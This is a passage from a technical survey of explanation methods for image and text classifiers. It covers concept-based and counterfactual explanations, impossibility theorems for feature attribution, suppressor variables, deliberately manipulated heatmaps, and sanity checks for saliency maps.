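A single photograph gives more direct evidence. A network labelled a cow on a road as a horse, and the map attributed the mistake to the surroundings. When Hoyer and colleagues removed the surroundings, the network labelled the cow correctly. The context was a shortcut in this case, but it can also be a sound basis for a label, as when a bicycle helps identify a person as a rider. The method doesn't distinguish between these uses of context, and it can't show whether the network needs the bicycle to be underneath the person.

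### Which concept the surroundings supplied

A heatmap also doesn't show what the network recognised in the places it highlights. In segmentation and detection, ordinary heatmaps often just resemble the outline or box that the network has already drawn, as Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) point out in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. Their method, L-CRP, splits the heatmap into separate maps for the concepts the network has learned, treating each channel of a layer (the output of one filter) as a concept.

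L-CRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, a procedure that starts with the score for an object and distributes it backwards through the network. If unit $j$ holds relevance $R_j$ and unit $i$ in the layer below contributed $z_{ij}$ to its total input, the relevance of unit $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

To draw the map for one concept, L-CRP sets the relevance of every other channel in the chosen layer to zero and propagates the remaining relevance back to the pixels. The user learns what the channel represents from the images in which it was most relevant. In one photograph, a network segmented a horse partly using a channel for vertical bars, and that channel's map highlighted a hurdle. The ordinary heatmap showed only each pixel's overall relevance.

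Dreyer and colleagues then give each concept a context score, averaged over $n$ images:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\text{positive relevance of concept } i \text{ outside the object in image } j}{\text{all positive relevance of concept } i \text{ in image } j}$$

A score of 0 means that the concept's evidence lies entirely on the object, and a score of 1 means that it lies entirely outside. The score must be calculated separately for each class. For example, one channel in the object detector YOLOv6 responded to a wavy texture in the blankets on beds, the feathers of birds and the water around boats. Its evidence therefore lies on the object for birds but in the context for boats.

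To check the scores, Dreyer and colleagues altered the backgrounds with noise or colour and recorded how much each concept's relevance changed. Across four networks, the correlation between context score and change ranged from 0.55 to 0.80. Scores based only on how active each channel was correlated almost as well (0.50 to 0.71), but they overestimated context and had a typical error of 0.40, against 0.17 for L-CRP. Because the context scores and the recorded changes are both calculated from relevance, this check shows that the scores are consistent with the method's own explanation of the network, but it does not show that the output depended on the background.

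Two further tests measured the network's output. Dreyer and colleagues had noticed that YOLOv6 used dog concepts when it detected frisbees. When they painted the dog out of a photograph, the network no longer detected the frisbee. They also switched off the network's dog channels, which lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in images with a dog and made no significant difference in images without one. This drop seems small, given that painting out the dog eliminated the detection. The network may have used the dog through other channels too, or the repainted patch may have disturbed it in some other way.

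Surfboards gave a similar result. Switching off person concepts hurt surfboard detection more than switching off surfboard concepts hurt person detection. In the training data, 97% of the images with a surfboard included a person, while only 5% of those with a person included a surfboard. Training on such data can lead a detector to rely on the person when detecting a surfboard, so it could miss a surfboard floating on its own.

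Concept maps take more work to read than a single heatmap. With the variant of relevance propagation that Dreyer and colleagues consider a good compromise, a user would have to study 18% to 42% of a layer's concepts, depending on the network, to cover 80% of the relevance. In a layer with 512 channels, even 18% is about 90 concepts, and a person has to name each one. The maps also show only where each concept appears, so they can show that a dog supported the frisbee detection, but not whether it mattered that the dog was leaping towards the frisbee.

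### Shrinking the neighbourhood

In their tissue study, Tomaszewska, Biecek and a colleague tested whether a model as a whole relied on the tissue around a patch. They cut away this surrounding tissue bit by bit. The correct label depended on the patch alone, so if performance falls as the surrounding strip shrinks, the model has come to rely on tissue it didn't need to consider.

The procedure needs no attribution method and works on any model, but it measures average performance over many images, so it can't show whether the neighbourhood mattered for one patient. Performance on narrow images may also fall because the model was trained only on wide ones. Training a second model on narrow images from the start would help to separate this effect from the loss of context. If the second model does as well as the first did on wide images, the neighbourhood added little useful information.

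A later study from the same group, which Tomaszewska and Biecek also describe, leaves the images intact. It examines models that divide a very large microscope slide into patches and give each one an attention weight. The researchers fitted a spatial regression, which allows for dependence between neighbouring patches, to predict these weights from the patches' features. From this they derived measures of how well the model preserves the spatial structure of the tissue. These measures describe the attention weights, not the model's output, so the usual doubts about attention as an explanation apply.

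### Rules about spatial relations

An explanation needs words to express an arrangement. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) gives several examples of what a coloured region cannot convey. Highlighting a building's windows does not distinguish a tower, whose windows are above each other, from a bungalow, whose windows are side by side. Highlighting a flower in somebody's hand does not convey that the person counts as harmless because the hand holds no weapon. Logical rules can state both how parts are related and that something is absent.

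Their method derives such rules from a trained network in four steps:

1. For each concept somebody has chosen, such as a nose, train a small linear classifier on one of the network's inner layers to mark where the concept appears.
2. Take the middle of the marked area as the position of that part.
3. Work out which parts are left of, right of, above or below which others. One part counts as above another if it is higher up and not too far to the side.
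4. Give a rule-learning program called Aleph 50 images that the network accepted and 50 that it rejected, choosing those closest to the borderline.

Aleph takes one accepted image and builds a very specific rule from the facts about it. It then drops conditions so that the rule covers more accepted images and as few rejected ones as possible. Finally, it sets aside the images the rule covers and repeats the process with the rest.

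Rabold and colleagues tried this on collages of faces. Half had the eyes, nose and mouth in their proper places, and the other half had them mixed up. Three networks learned to tell the two kinds apart with more than 99% accuracy. For one of them, VGG16, Aleph produced the rule that an image is a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and a third part above the nose. The third part must be an eye, since eyes are the only other parts. Unlike a heatmap, the rule specifies how the features have to be placed.

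The rules matched the networks' outputs on 99.05% to 99.75% of the test images. This agreement does not establish that the explanations are faithful, as Rabold and colleagues conclude it does, because the networks were almost always right. Any rule that correctly describes a proper face would match their outputs almost as often, whatever cue the networks had used. Rabold and colleagues did paste features into both kinds of collage, so that traces of editing would not distinguish the mixed-up ones. The linear classifiers also showed that the inner layers contain information about where the parts are, but a network's output may not depend on all the information its layers contain. A stronger test would use images on which the rule and a rival cue lead to different answers, as Belsare and colleagues did with their two copies of a network.

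The method also requires a fixed number of parts of roughly constant size, and each concept needed about 500 images with the part outlined. The rules can include only concepts that someone has chosen. If the network used skin texture and nobody supplied a detector for it, Aleph would search for the best rule about noses and mouths instead. Rabold and colleagues did not test whether people understand the rules.

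Their rules describe the network's behaviour in general. An earlier paper from the same group, *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (2019), combined Aleph with LIME to produce rules for a single image, which somebody disputing one alarm would need. The group has continued to work on relational explanations, for example in Rabold's dissertation, *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains* (2024). However, the face collages differ greatly from a street scene. A rule that an alarm sounds if a person with a knife faces another person would require reliable detectors for people, knives and the direction somebody is facing.

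### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is an edited copy of the input for which the model gives a different answer. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) contrast this with highlighting, which shows where the model found its evidence rather than what would have to change. They expect counterfactuals to be especially useful in medicine, where the evidence often lies in texture and structure. For example, where a heatmap can colour a hazy patch of lung, a counterfactual can show the same patch without the haze.

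In outline, the method looks for an image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that the model assigns } x' \text{ to the other class}$$

where $d$ measures how far $x'$ is from the original $x$. On its own, this search tends to find tiny changes that flip the output and mean nothing to a person. A generative model, trained to produce realistic images, keeps the search among pictures that could actually occur. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* lists the standards a medical counterfactual should meet: it should stay close to the original, change few things, be medically possible and reflect what the model really does.

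Generators offer different kinds of control. *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* describes a technique that edits only a region the user selects. In a picture of a junction, it might turn a green traffic light red without changing anything else. Another technique produces altered versions of an image that move the model's probability to any chosen value, so a user can watch a finding appear step by step. For brain scans, *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes a system that adds or removes signs of disease to raise or lower a classifier's confidence. These changes correlated highly with known disease patterns.

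*Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* reports that eye specialists could hardly distinguish the generated pictures of retinas from real ones. This shows that the pictures are plausible, while the evidence that they are faithful to the model comes from running the edited image through it. If the model's answer changes, something in the edit must have made the difference, which a heatmap cannot establish.

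It can still be hard to tell which part of an edit changed the score. Suppose a tester uses a generator to turn an X-ray showing a collapsed lung and a tube into a healthy one. Because tubes and collapsed lungs often appear together in the training images, the generator may remove the tube along with the collapse. The score falls and the picture looks right, but the tester does not know which of the two the model had used. Two of the standards for medical counterfactuals conflict here, because changing only one thing may produce a picture that would never occur in a hospital, while preserving the usual correlations changes several things at once. The tester can address this by making two more edits, one that removes only the tube and one that restores only the lung, and comparing the scores.

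Edits of this kind can also turn the person with the knife around, which is the test of arrangement suggested earlier. If the alarm stops, it depended on the person's direction in that scene; if it continues, it did not, even if a heatmap highlighted the person's face. Each pair of original and edited images tests one change in one scene, so an audit of the whole model needs many pairs. Someone also has to choose which relations to change or look for a pattern in the generated pairs.

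### Words in context

A word's context is the rest of the text. A moderator would treat an insult in a threat differently from the same insult in a message reporting the threat. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, developed context-aware layer-wise Integrated Gradients (CA-LIG) to account for such dependencies in transformers.

CA-LIG first applies Integrated Gradients to the vectors inside the network, at every layer, instead of to the input alone. The relevance of word $t$ at layer $l$ is

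$$R_t^{(l)} = \sum_j \big(h_{tj} - h'_{tj}\big)\, \bar{g}_{tj}$$

where $h_{tj}$ is entry $j$ of the word's vector at that layer, $h'_{tj}$ is its baseline value, and $\bar{g}_{tj}$ is the slope of the class score with respect to that entry, averaged over a number of steps from the baseline to the actual vectors. The method then computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, $\nabla A$, which measures how sensitive the output is to the link between any two words. It combines the two quantities in each layer and multiplies the layers together, as attention rollout does:

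$$\bar{A} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big[\lambda\,(\nabla A \odot \hat{R}) + (1-\lambda)\,\hat{R}\big] + I, \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)} \bar{A}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(B)}$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the relevance after rescaling, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $I$ is the identity matrix, $B$ is the number of layers, and the mean runs over the attention heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights within a layer. Mersha and Kalita set $\lambda$ to 1 in all their experiments, so the second term in the brackets disappears and relevance enters only as a weight on the attention gradients. The combination no longer satisfies completeness exactly, and Mersha and Kalita claim only that the final map approximately conserves relevance.

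In a plausibility test on film reviews, CA-LIG agreed better than five other methods with the words that human annotators had marked as reasons for the verdict. The faithfulness test used pictures of cats and dogs. When the researchers restored parts of a blurred image in the order given by the map, the area under the model's confidence curve was 0.617, compared with 0.567 for the best rival. When they deleted parts instead, the area was 0.215, compared with 0.237, where lower is better. These gains are modest and come from images, while most of the claims about context concern text.

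For hate speech, the study offers only examples. Mersha and Kalita used 15,100 labelled Amharic texts and two multilingual models, XLM-R and AfroLM. In one hateful post, the map put the strongest colour on words that mean "these stupid" and "should be excluded", and left purely grammatical words white. The map is sensible, but the study did not score it or remove the highlighted words to see whether the classification changed. The example also does not show that the method is sensitive to context, because a method that scored each word by itself might pick out the same two phrases. A better test would keep the abusive phrase but change its context, for instance by having the writer quote the phrase to condemn it, and then check whether the map changes when the model's answer does.

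Mersha and Kalita also infer connections between words from their maps. In a post about Christianity, they take the colour on "return" and "christ" as a sign that the model linked the two. The matrix $C$ contains a value for every pair of words, but the published maps give each word only one colour, so two coloured words may have contributed independently. Integrated Hessians, an older method that Mersha and Kalita use for comparison, scores pairs directly. It extends Integrated Gradients to second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one input changes with another. A pair score of this kind would distinguish the two models in the knife example.

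The computation required is a serious obstacle to scoring pairs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and even its 196 patches form 19,110 pairs, far too many to display. CA-LIG also requires a lot of computation, about 600 forward and backward passes for each text with 12 layers and 50 steps. Mersha and Kalita recommend it for audits after the fact. A platform could use it when someone appeals the removal of a post, but could hardly run it on every post it checks.

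### What each method can express

The table compares the methods by the kinds of context described earlier. An entry means that the method could in principle express that kind of context, whether or not anyone has shown that it does so faithfully.

| Method | Things that appear together | Neighbourhood | Spatial relations | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid saliency | Yes, as places in the image | Yes | No | No |
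| L-CRP | Yes, as concepts that a person has to name | Yes, as the share of relevance outside the object | No | No |
| Neighbourhood shrinking | No | Yes, for the model as a whole | No | No |
| Rules learned with Aleph | Yes, for concepts chosen beforehand | No | Left, right, above and below | No |
| Counterfactual images | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the generator can rearrange the scene | Yes, if it can resize one object and keep the rest |
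| CA-LIG | Yes, as one score per word | No separate measure | No | Not applicable to text |
| Integrated Hessians | Yes, as a joint effect of two inputs | No separate measure | Only that a pair mattered, not which relation | No |

The methods that can express relations have complementary weaknesses. A learned rule states a relation, but it may not match what the network used. A counterfactual shows that a change affected the prediction, but a person still has to describe what changed. An auditor could therefore use a rule to propose a relation and edited images to test it. For the face collages, the auditor would move the nose below the mouth in a proper face, leave everything else alone, and check whether the network still classifies the image as a face.

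## What can be proved about heatmaps

A proof can cover every model of a given type, as long as its assumptions hold, while a test with edited images can settle a question only for the model tested. Several proofs show limits on what a reader can infer from the scores in a heatmap. Others show that a heatmap can highlight inputs that are not evidence for the answer, or that someone can deliberately alter a heatmap while the model's output stays almost the same.

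### From a score to the model's behaviour

People tend to expect a model's output to change when an object's surroundings change if the heatmap shows those surroundings as bright, and to stay the same if it shows them as dark. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that for two widely used methods this inference can be no better than guessing.

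The theorem applies to attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP estimates Shapley values by averaging over every order in which the inputs could be switched on. The theorem also requires models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces further away, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. Finally, the baseline must reach beyond the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image normally does.

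A case with one input shows why the inference fails. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 2, and compare three models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Effect of a small increase from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ up to 1, then constant | 0 | 1 | None |
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | Output rises |
| $x$ up to 1.5, then $3-x$ | 0 | 1 | Output falls |

Completeness forces all three scores to be 1, so the user cannot learn from the score what a small change would do. Scores can also differ when models behave the same near 2. Lowering a model's output at 0 to −5 raises the score to 6 without changing anything near 2. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because such a model might depend on only one of them.

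To state the result in general, suppose a user looks at the scores and decides whether a model does A or B near the input. Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right over all the models that do A, and sensitivity is the lowest chance over all those that do B. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gives ½ for each, so it already reaches the limit.

This is a worst case, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For one simple family of models, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, they prove the sign of the score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients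 did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did clearly better than guessing on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did on the three image datasets.

The image experiments are less informative about ordinary use than the theorem, because they tested single pixels, ten at a time, whereas a radiologist looks at whole regions. The theorem also applies to groups of features, so reading a heatmap by region does not avoid the problem. The theorem does not show that Integrated Gradients miscalculates. The method divides the difference in output from the baseline among the features, and the mistake is to use that division to infer the effect of nearby changes to the input. Grad-CAM and occlusion are not complete in this sense, so the theorem does not cover them, but that is not evidence in their favour.

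The plain gradient is an exception for small enough changes, since it measures exactly those, but hiding a chest tube is a larger change. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) take this further. They start with all the models that could have produced a given prediction and keep only those that would also have produced the given explanation. They count the explanation as informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning that it is less able to fit random labels. For differentiable functions in general, neither a gradient nor a counterfactual is informative by this definition. Knowing the slope at one point rules out some functions, but the rest can still do almost anything elsewhere.

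Explanations become informative when the developer provides further guarantees. A gradient helps if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be low, and a counterfactual helps if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The developer can also guarantee that an explanation holds across a whole region around the input. Günther and colleagues consider the attempt to explain arbitrarily complex models point by point without such guarantees "doomed to fail for fundamental mathematical reasons". Their conclusion depends on measuring explanations by what they reveal about the model as a whole. But a patient disputing one result may only need to know that removing the tube from the image reverses it, which one edited image can show even if the rest of the model remains unknown. Their analysis also deals with tabular data, although they expect it to hold more widely.

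### What repeated queries can settle

Once the question is fixed, running the model can answer it directly. Bilodeau and colleagues work this out for a watermark on an X-ray. Assume that the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as a pixel's value. The tester tries $n$ random values for one pixel within a range $\delta$ and looks for a change in the output of at least $\varepsilon$. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

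$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and by the same arithmetic 20 pixels would take about 200 million.

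These numbers are so large because the tester is looking for a response to any combination of changes. Testing a single change, such as painting out the tube, takes only two runs, one with the tube and one without, but somebody has to know which change to test.

Redundant cues show what a few well-chosen runs add to a heatmap. Let $a$ be 1 if a chest tube is visible and 0 if not, and let $b$ be the same for the edge of a collapsed lung. With two inputs and a baseline of 0, the Shapley value of $a$ is

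$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,1) - f(0,1)\big]$$

The first bracket is what the tube contributes when it is added first, and the second is what it contributes when it is added after the lung edge. The original image in the table contains both cues. The last two columns give the tube's score, then the lung edge's.

| Model | Complete | Tube hidden | Lung edge hidden | Both hidden | Occlusion | Shapley |
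|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Average of $a$ and $b$ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Smaller of $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |

The first row shows the weakness of occlusion noted earlier. Either cue is enough by itself, so both get zero. Shapley values avoid this error but give the same map for all three models. The difference between the models matters for an untreated patient, who has a collapsed lung but no tube. The first model gives that patient a score of 1, the second ½ and the third 0. Running each model on all four combinations of the two cues distinguishes the models completely. With ten regions there are 1,024 combinations, so a tester again has to choose which ones to run.

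Redundancy also makes heatmaps unstable when a developer retrains a model. Two networks trained on the same X-rays may be equally accurate even if one relies on the tube and the other on the lung edge. A ranking that stays the same for both must misdescribe at least one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a general, computer-checked proof that no ranking of collinear features (ones with overlapping information) can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The core argument assumes only that equally good models can rely on different features. After a software update, a hospital might therefore see the highlighting move from one cue to the other with no change in accuracy, and both maps could be faithful.

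### Inputs that help without being evidence

Context can improve a prediction without being evidence for the answer. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need a patient's age to interpret the reading. Age is then a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the label by itself but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another input. They suggest that lighting, weather or an object partly covering the one of interest could be suppressor variables in images.

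The smallest case has two inputs. Suppose $z$ is +1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one, and $d$ is the exposure of the X-ray, which is independent of the disease. The brightness of a spot in the lung is $x_1 = z + d$, and the brightness of an empty corner is $x_2 = d$. The perfect model subtracts one from the other:

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = (z + d) - d = z$$

The corner alone contains no information about the disease, but the model needs it. If a sick patient's X-ray is badly underexposed, with $d = -3$, then $x_1 = -2$, $x_2 = -3$ and the output is correctly 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns −2 to the spot and +3 to the corner. The map therefore shows the empty corner as evidence for disease and the spot in the lung as evidence against it.

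*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores for a more general version with two inputs whose Gaussian noise is correlated. If $c$ is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the noise levels, the best linear model gives the suppressor a weight $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times that of the informative input. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative input's in magnitude, so keeping only the highest scores does not remove the suppressor. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals all gave the suppressor importance. The few methods that gave it exactly zero also used the statistics of the training data.

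Researchers disagree about whether a map should highlight the corner. Haufe and colleagues hold that a method fit for the usual purposes must give importance only to inputs statistically associated with the label. People assume that a highlighted region carries information about the disease. They may then reject a sound model because the region looks irrelevant, or come to believe the region is a sign of illness. The same applies to a protected attribute such as sex, which a model might use only to remove its effect from other inputs.

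By the definition of faithfulness, however, a heatmap should highlight the corner. Without the corner, the model would give the underexposed X-ray a score of −2 and classify the patient as healthy, which anyone who crops the images needs to know. For the same reason, maps that highlight the corner score well on perturbation tests. This is the right result if the aim is to find out what the output depends on, though Haufe and colleagues count it against the tests.

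Specifying the proposed change resolves much of the disagreement. If a technician alters the exposure, both brightness values shift together and the output stays the same. If someone edits only the corner of the finished image, the output changes. Haufe and colleagues use the first kind of change to question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor at all. A developer checking what will break the model needs to know that editing the corner changes the output, while a doctor looking for signs of disease needs to know that the corner is not one, and a single colour cannot show both.

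This matters for context because much of what surrounds an object could help correct how the object is read. A highlighted background may be a shortcut, like the chest tube, or a legitimate correction, like the exposure. Wilming and colleagues note that attribution methods do not distinguish these cases. The weights alone cannot distinguish them either, since the same weights applied to two independent inputs would add up separate pieces of evidence. It helps to check whether the highlighted region predicts the label by itself, which the tube does and the exposure does not.

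The check fails when the label depends on an arrangement. In the earlier knife example, if all four combinations of direction and position are equally likely, neither direction nor position predicts a threat by itself. A rule that requires each input to be associated with the label on its own would leave both people dark, although their arrangement is the evidence. Wilming and colleagues recognise that their one-input-at-a-time definition needs further work for such interactions.

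A recent method tries to remove suppressors from the map while keeping it tied to the model. PatternLocal, which Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) introduce in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, first approximates the model near the input with a linear one. It then looks at similar examples in the training data and measures how each input varies with the output of that approximation:

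$$a_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_j, \tilde{y})}{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde{y})}$$

In the X-ray case, $\tilde{y}$ equals $z$. The corner contains only $d$, which is independent of $z$, so its score is 0, while the spot gets 1. Gjølbye and colleagues use the model's output rather than the true label because a map based on the label would explain the task instead of the model. They show that the method also works for a nonlinear example in which gradients, LIME and SHAP all highlight the suppressor. The method requires representative training data with enough examples close to the input, which a patient or an outside auditor may not have. Because the map leaves the corner dark, it also does not show that cropping the corner would break the model.

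How often suppressors distort real heatmaps is unknown. The simulations in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) deliberately included them, and the paper acknowledges that suppressors' effect in practice is hard to estimate and may vary between fields.

### Maps altered on purpose

Misleading maps can also be produced deliberately. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) show in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that someone who can alter the input can also choose the map. Their algorithm looks for a barely visible change to an image that brings its heatmap close to a chosen target while keeping the network's output almost constant. They ran it on 100 photographs for each of six attribution methods, using the heatmap of a different photograph as the target, so a picture of a dog could get the map of a cat. The classification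 never changed, and the typical shift in the output was around 0.001. Three other network designs gave comparable results.

When a score is the larger of two cues, $a = 1.00$ and $b = 0.99$, its gradient is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. If $b$ rises to 1.01, the score rises by only 0.01, but the gradient map switches completely from $a$ to $b$. ReLU networks have many kinks like this, where the gradient jumps. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a smoothed network, the normalised gradient map changes by at most the greatest curvature of the surface of equal output multiplied by the distance travelled along that surface.

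Their remedy, which follows from this bound, is to lower the curvature by computing the map on a copy of the network with a smooth curve in place of each ReLU. Smoothing recovered the original maps, and an attacker who knew about it had much less success, though smoothing does not rule out manipulation. Later work extends the attack to other systems. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports targeted changes to the maps of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) use inaudible changes to distort the heatmaps of fake-audio detectors.

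The owner of a model can change its heatmaps without changing the input. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that for any classifier there is another that gives the same outputs on all the data but has almost any heatmap the owner wants. They assume that realistic inputs occupy a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs. This is plausible for images, because most random arrangements of pixels don't look like anything. Training fixes the model's slopes only along the surface, so the owner can choose its slopes in the other directions. If the surface has $d$ dimensions and the space has $D$, the average squared gap between the new map and the target is at most $d/D$, after rescaling.

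Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (+1 for men, −1 for women) and income:

$$g = 0.9\,x_{\text{gender}} + 0.1\,x_{\text{income}}$$

A gradient map exposes the discrimination immediately. The bank then adds the tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and includes a term that is zero for every real applicant:

$$\tilde{g} = g + 1000\,(0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}})$$

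Every decision stays the same, but the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for tax. The map suggests that the bank looked only at finances.

Anders and colleagues trained manipulated image classifiers to produce heatmaps in the shape of the number 42. A single network did this for plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input and Integrated Gradients, and its accuracy fell by about 0.2 percent. Comparing several gradient-based maps would therefore not have revealed the manipulation. Their defence keeps only the part of a map that lies along the surface of realistic data, which gives the same result for the bank's two models. That surface is hard to estimate. For CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, it took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and Anders and colleagues expect larger images to be a challenge.

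These experiments show what an owner could do, but not that any company has done it. They still mean that an owner's heatmap cannot serve as independent proof that a decision was sound. An owner may not even need to manipulate the model. Haufe and colleagues note that because heatmap methods disagree, a provider who has to justify a decision can pick a convenient map.

Access to the model is more useful to the person challenging the decision. An auditor could submit the same loan application twice, once for a man and once for a woman with identical income and tax. In both versions of the bank's model, the scores would differ by 1.8, which multiplies the odds of approval by about six. The test works because both applications are realistic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack on LIME and SHAP, which query the model with artificial mixtures of inputs. A model can be built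 to discriminate against real applicants but not on those mixtures. An owner could in principle train an image model to respond differently when grey squares cover part of the image. An auditor who wants to know whether a chest tube affected the prediction would therefore do better to submit an X-ray from which the tube has been convincingly removed.

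## Experiments in which the context a model uses is known

Painting a chest tube out of an X-ray can show that the tube affected the model's score, but not what a correct heatmap would look like, because the model may also have used many other things. To grade a heatmap, experimenters need a model whose evidence they already know. They usually make one, either by erasing what a network has learned or by controlling what decides the label in its training images. Hoyer and colleagues did the latter with textures they put behind handwritten digits.

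| What the experimenter does | What a faithful heatmap should do |
|---|---|
| Replaces a network's weights with random numbers, or shuffles the labels before training | Change substantially, because the real link between images and labels is gone |
| Trains one network to label objects and another to label the scenes behind them | Highlight the object for the first network and the scene for the second |
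| Plants a cue, such as a hospital tag, in the images of one class | Highlight the cue for a network that relies on it, but not for one that ignores it |
| Adds an artificial lesion to an image | Highlight the lesion |
| Replaces or corrupts the background behind an object | Change in line with the effect on the output |

### Random weights and random labels

If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

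Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when layers were randomized. Guided Backprop, which computes gradients but discards the negative values on the way back through each ReLU, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map, failed for the same reason. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

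A very small network shows where the edges come from. Suppose it slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured area, $a$ follows the same pattern around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it. An outline can therefore appear in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

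After several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, the Integrated Gradients map of a bird still looked like the bird. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar, but when the signs were kept, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. For a linear model and a black baseline, the method gives pixel $i$ its weight times its brightness, $w_i x_i$. If the weights are random, black pixels still get zero and bright pixels tend to get large values with random signs, so a display that ignores the signs shows a noisy copy of the photograph.

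In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Gradient maps changed substantially, but Guided Backprop still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, and the digit's shape remained clear in the Integrated Gradients maps. A viewer could easily have taken these last two kinds of map for sensible explanations.

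Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong part of the image. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients. A gradient map might then change mostly because of this noise.

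*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both tests to networks that locate objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to HiT, the transformer it introduces, and finds little similarity between the maps before and after. It concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". This conclusion is too strong, because the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

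### Objects pasted into scenes

A stricter test uses two networks that should have different maps for the same image. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them at random positions into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every one of the 10 kinds of object appeared in every one of the 10 kinds of scene, 1,000 times each. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, then checked what each had come to rely on:

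| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
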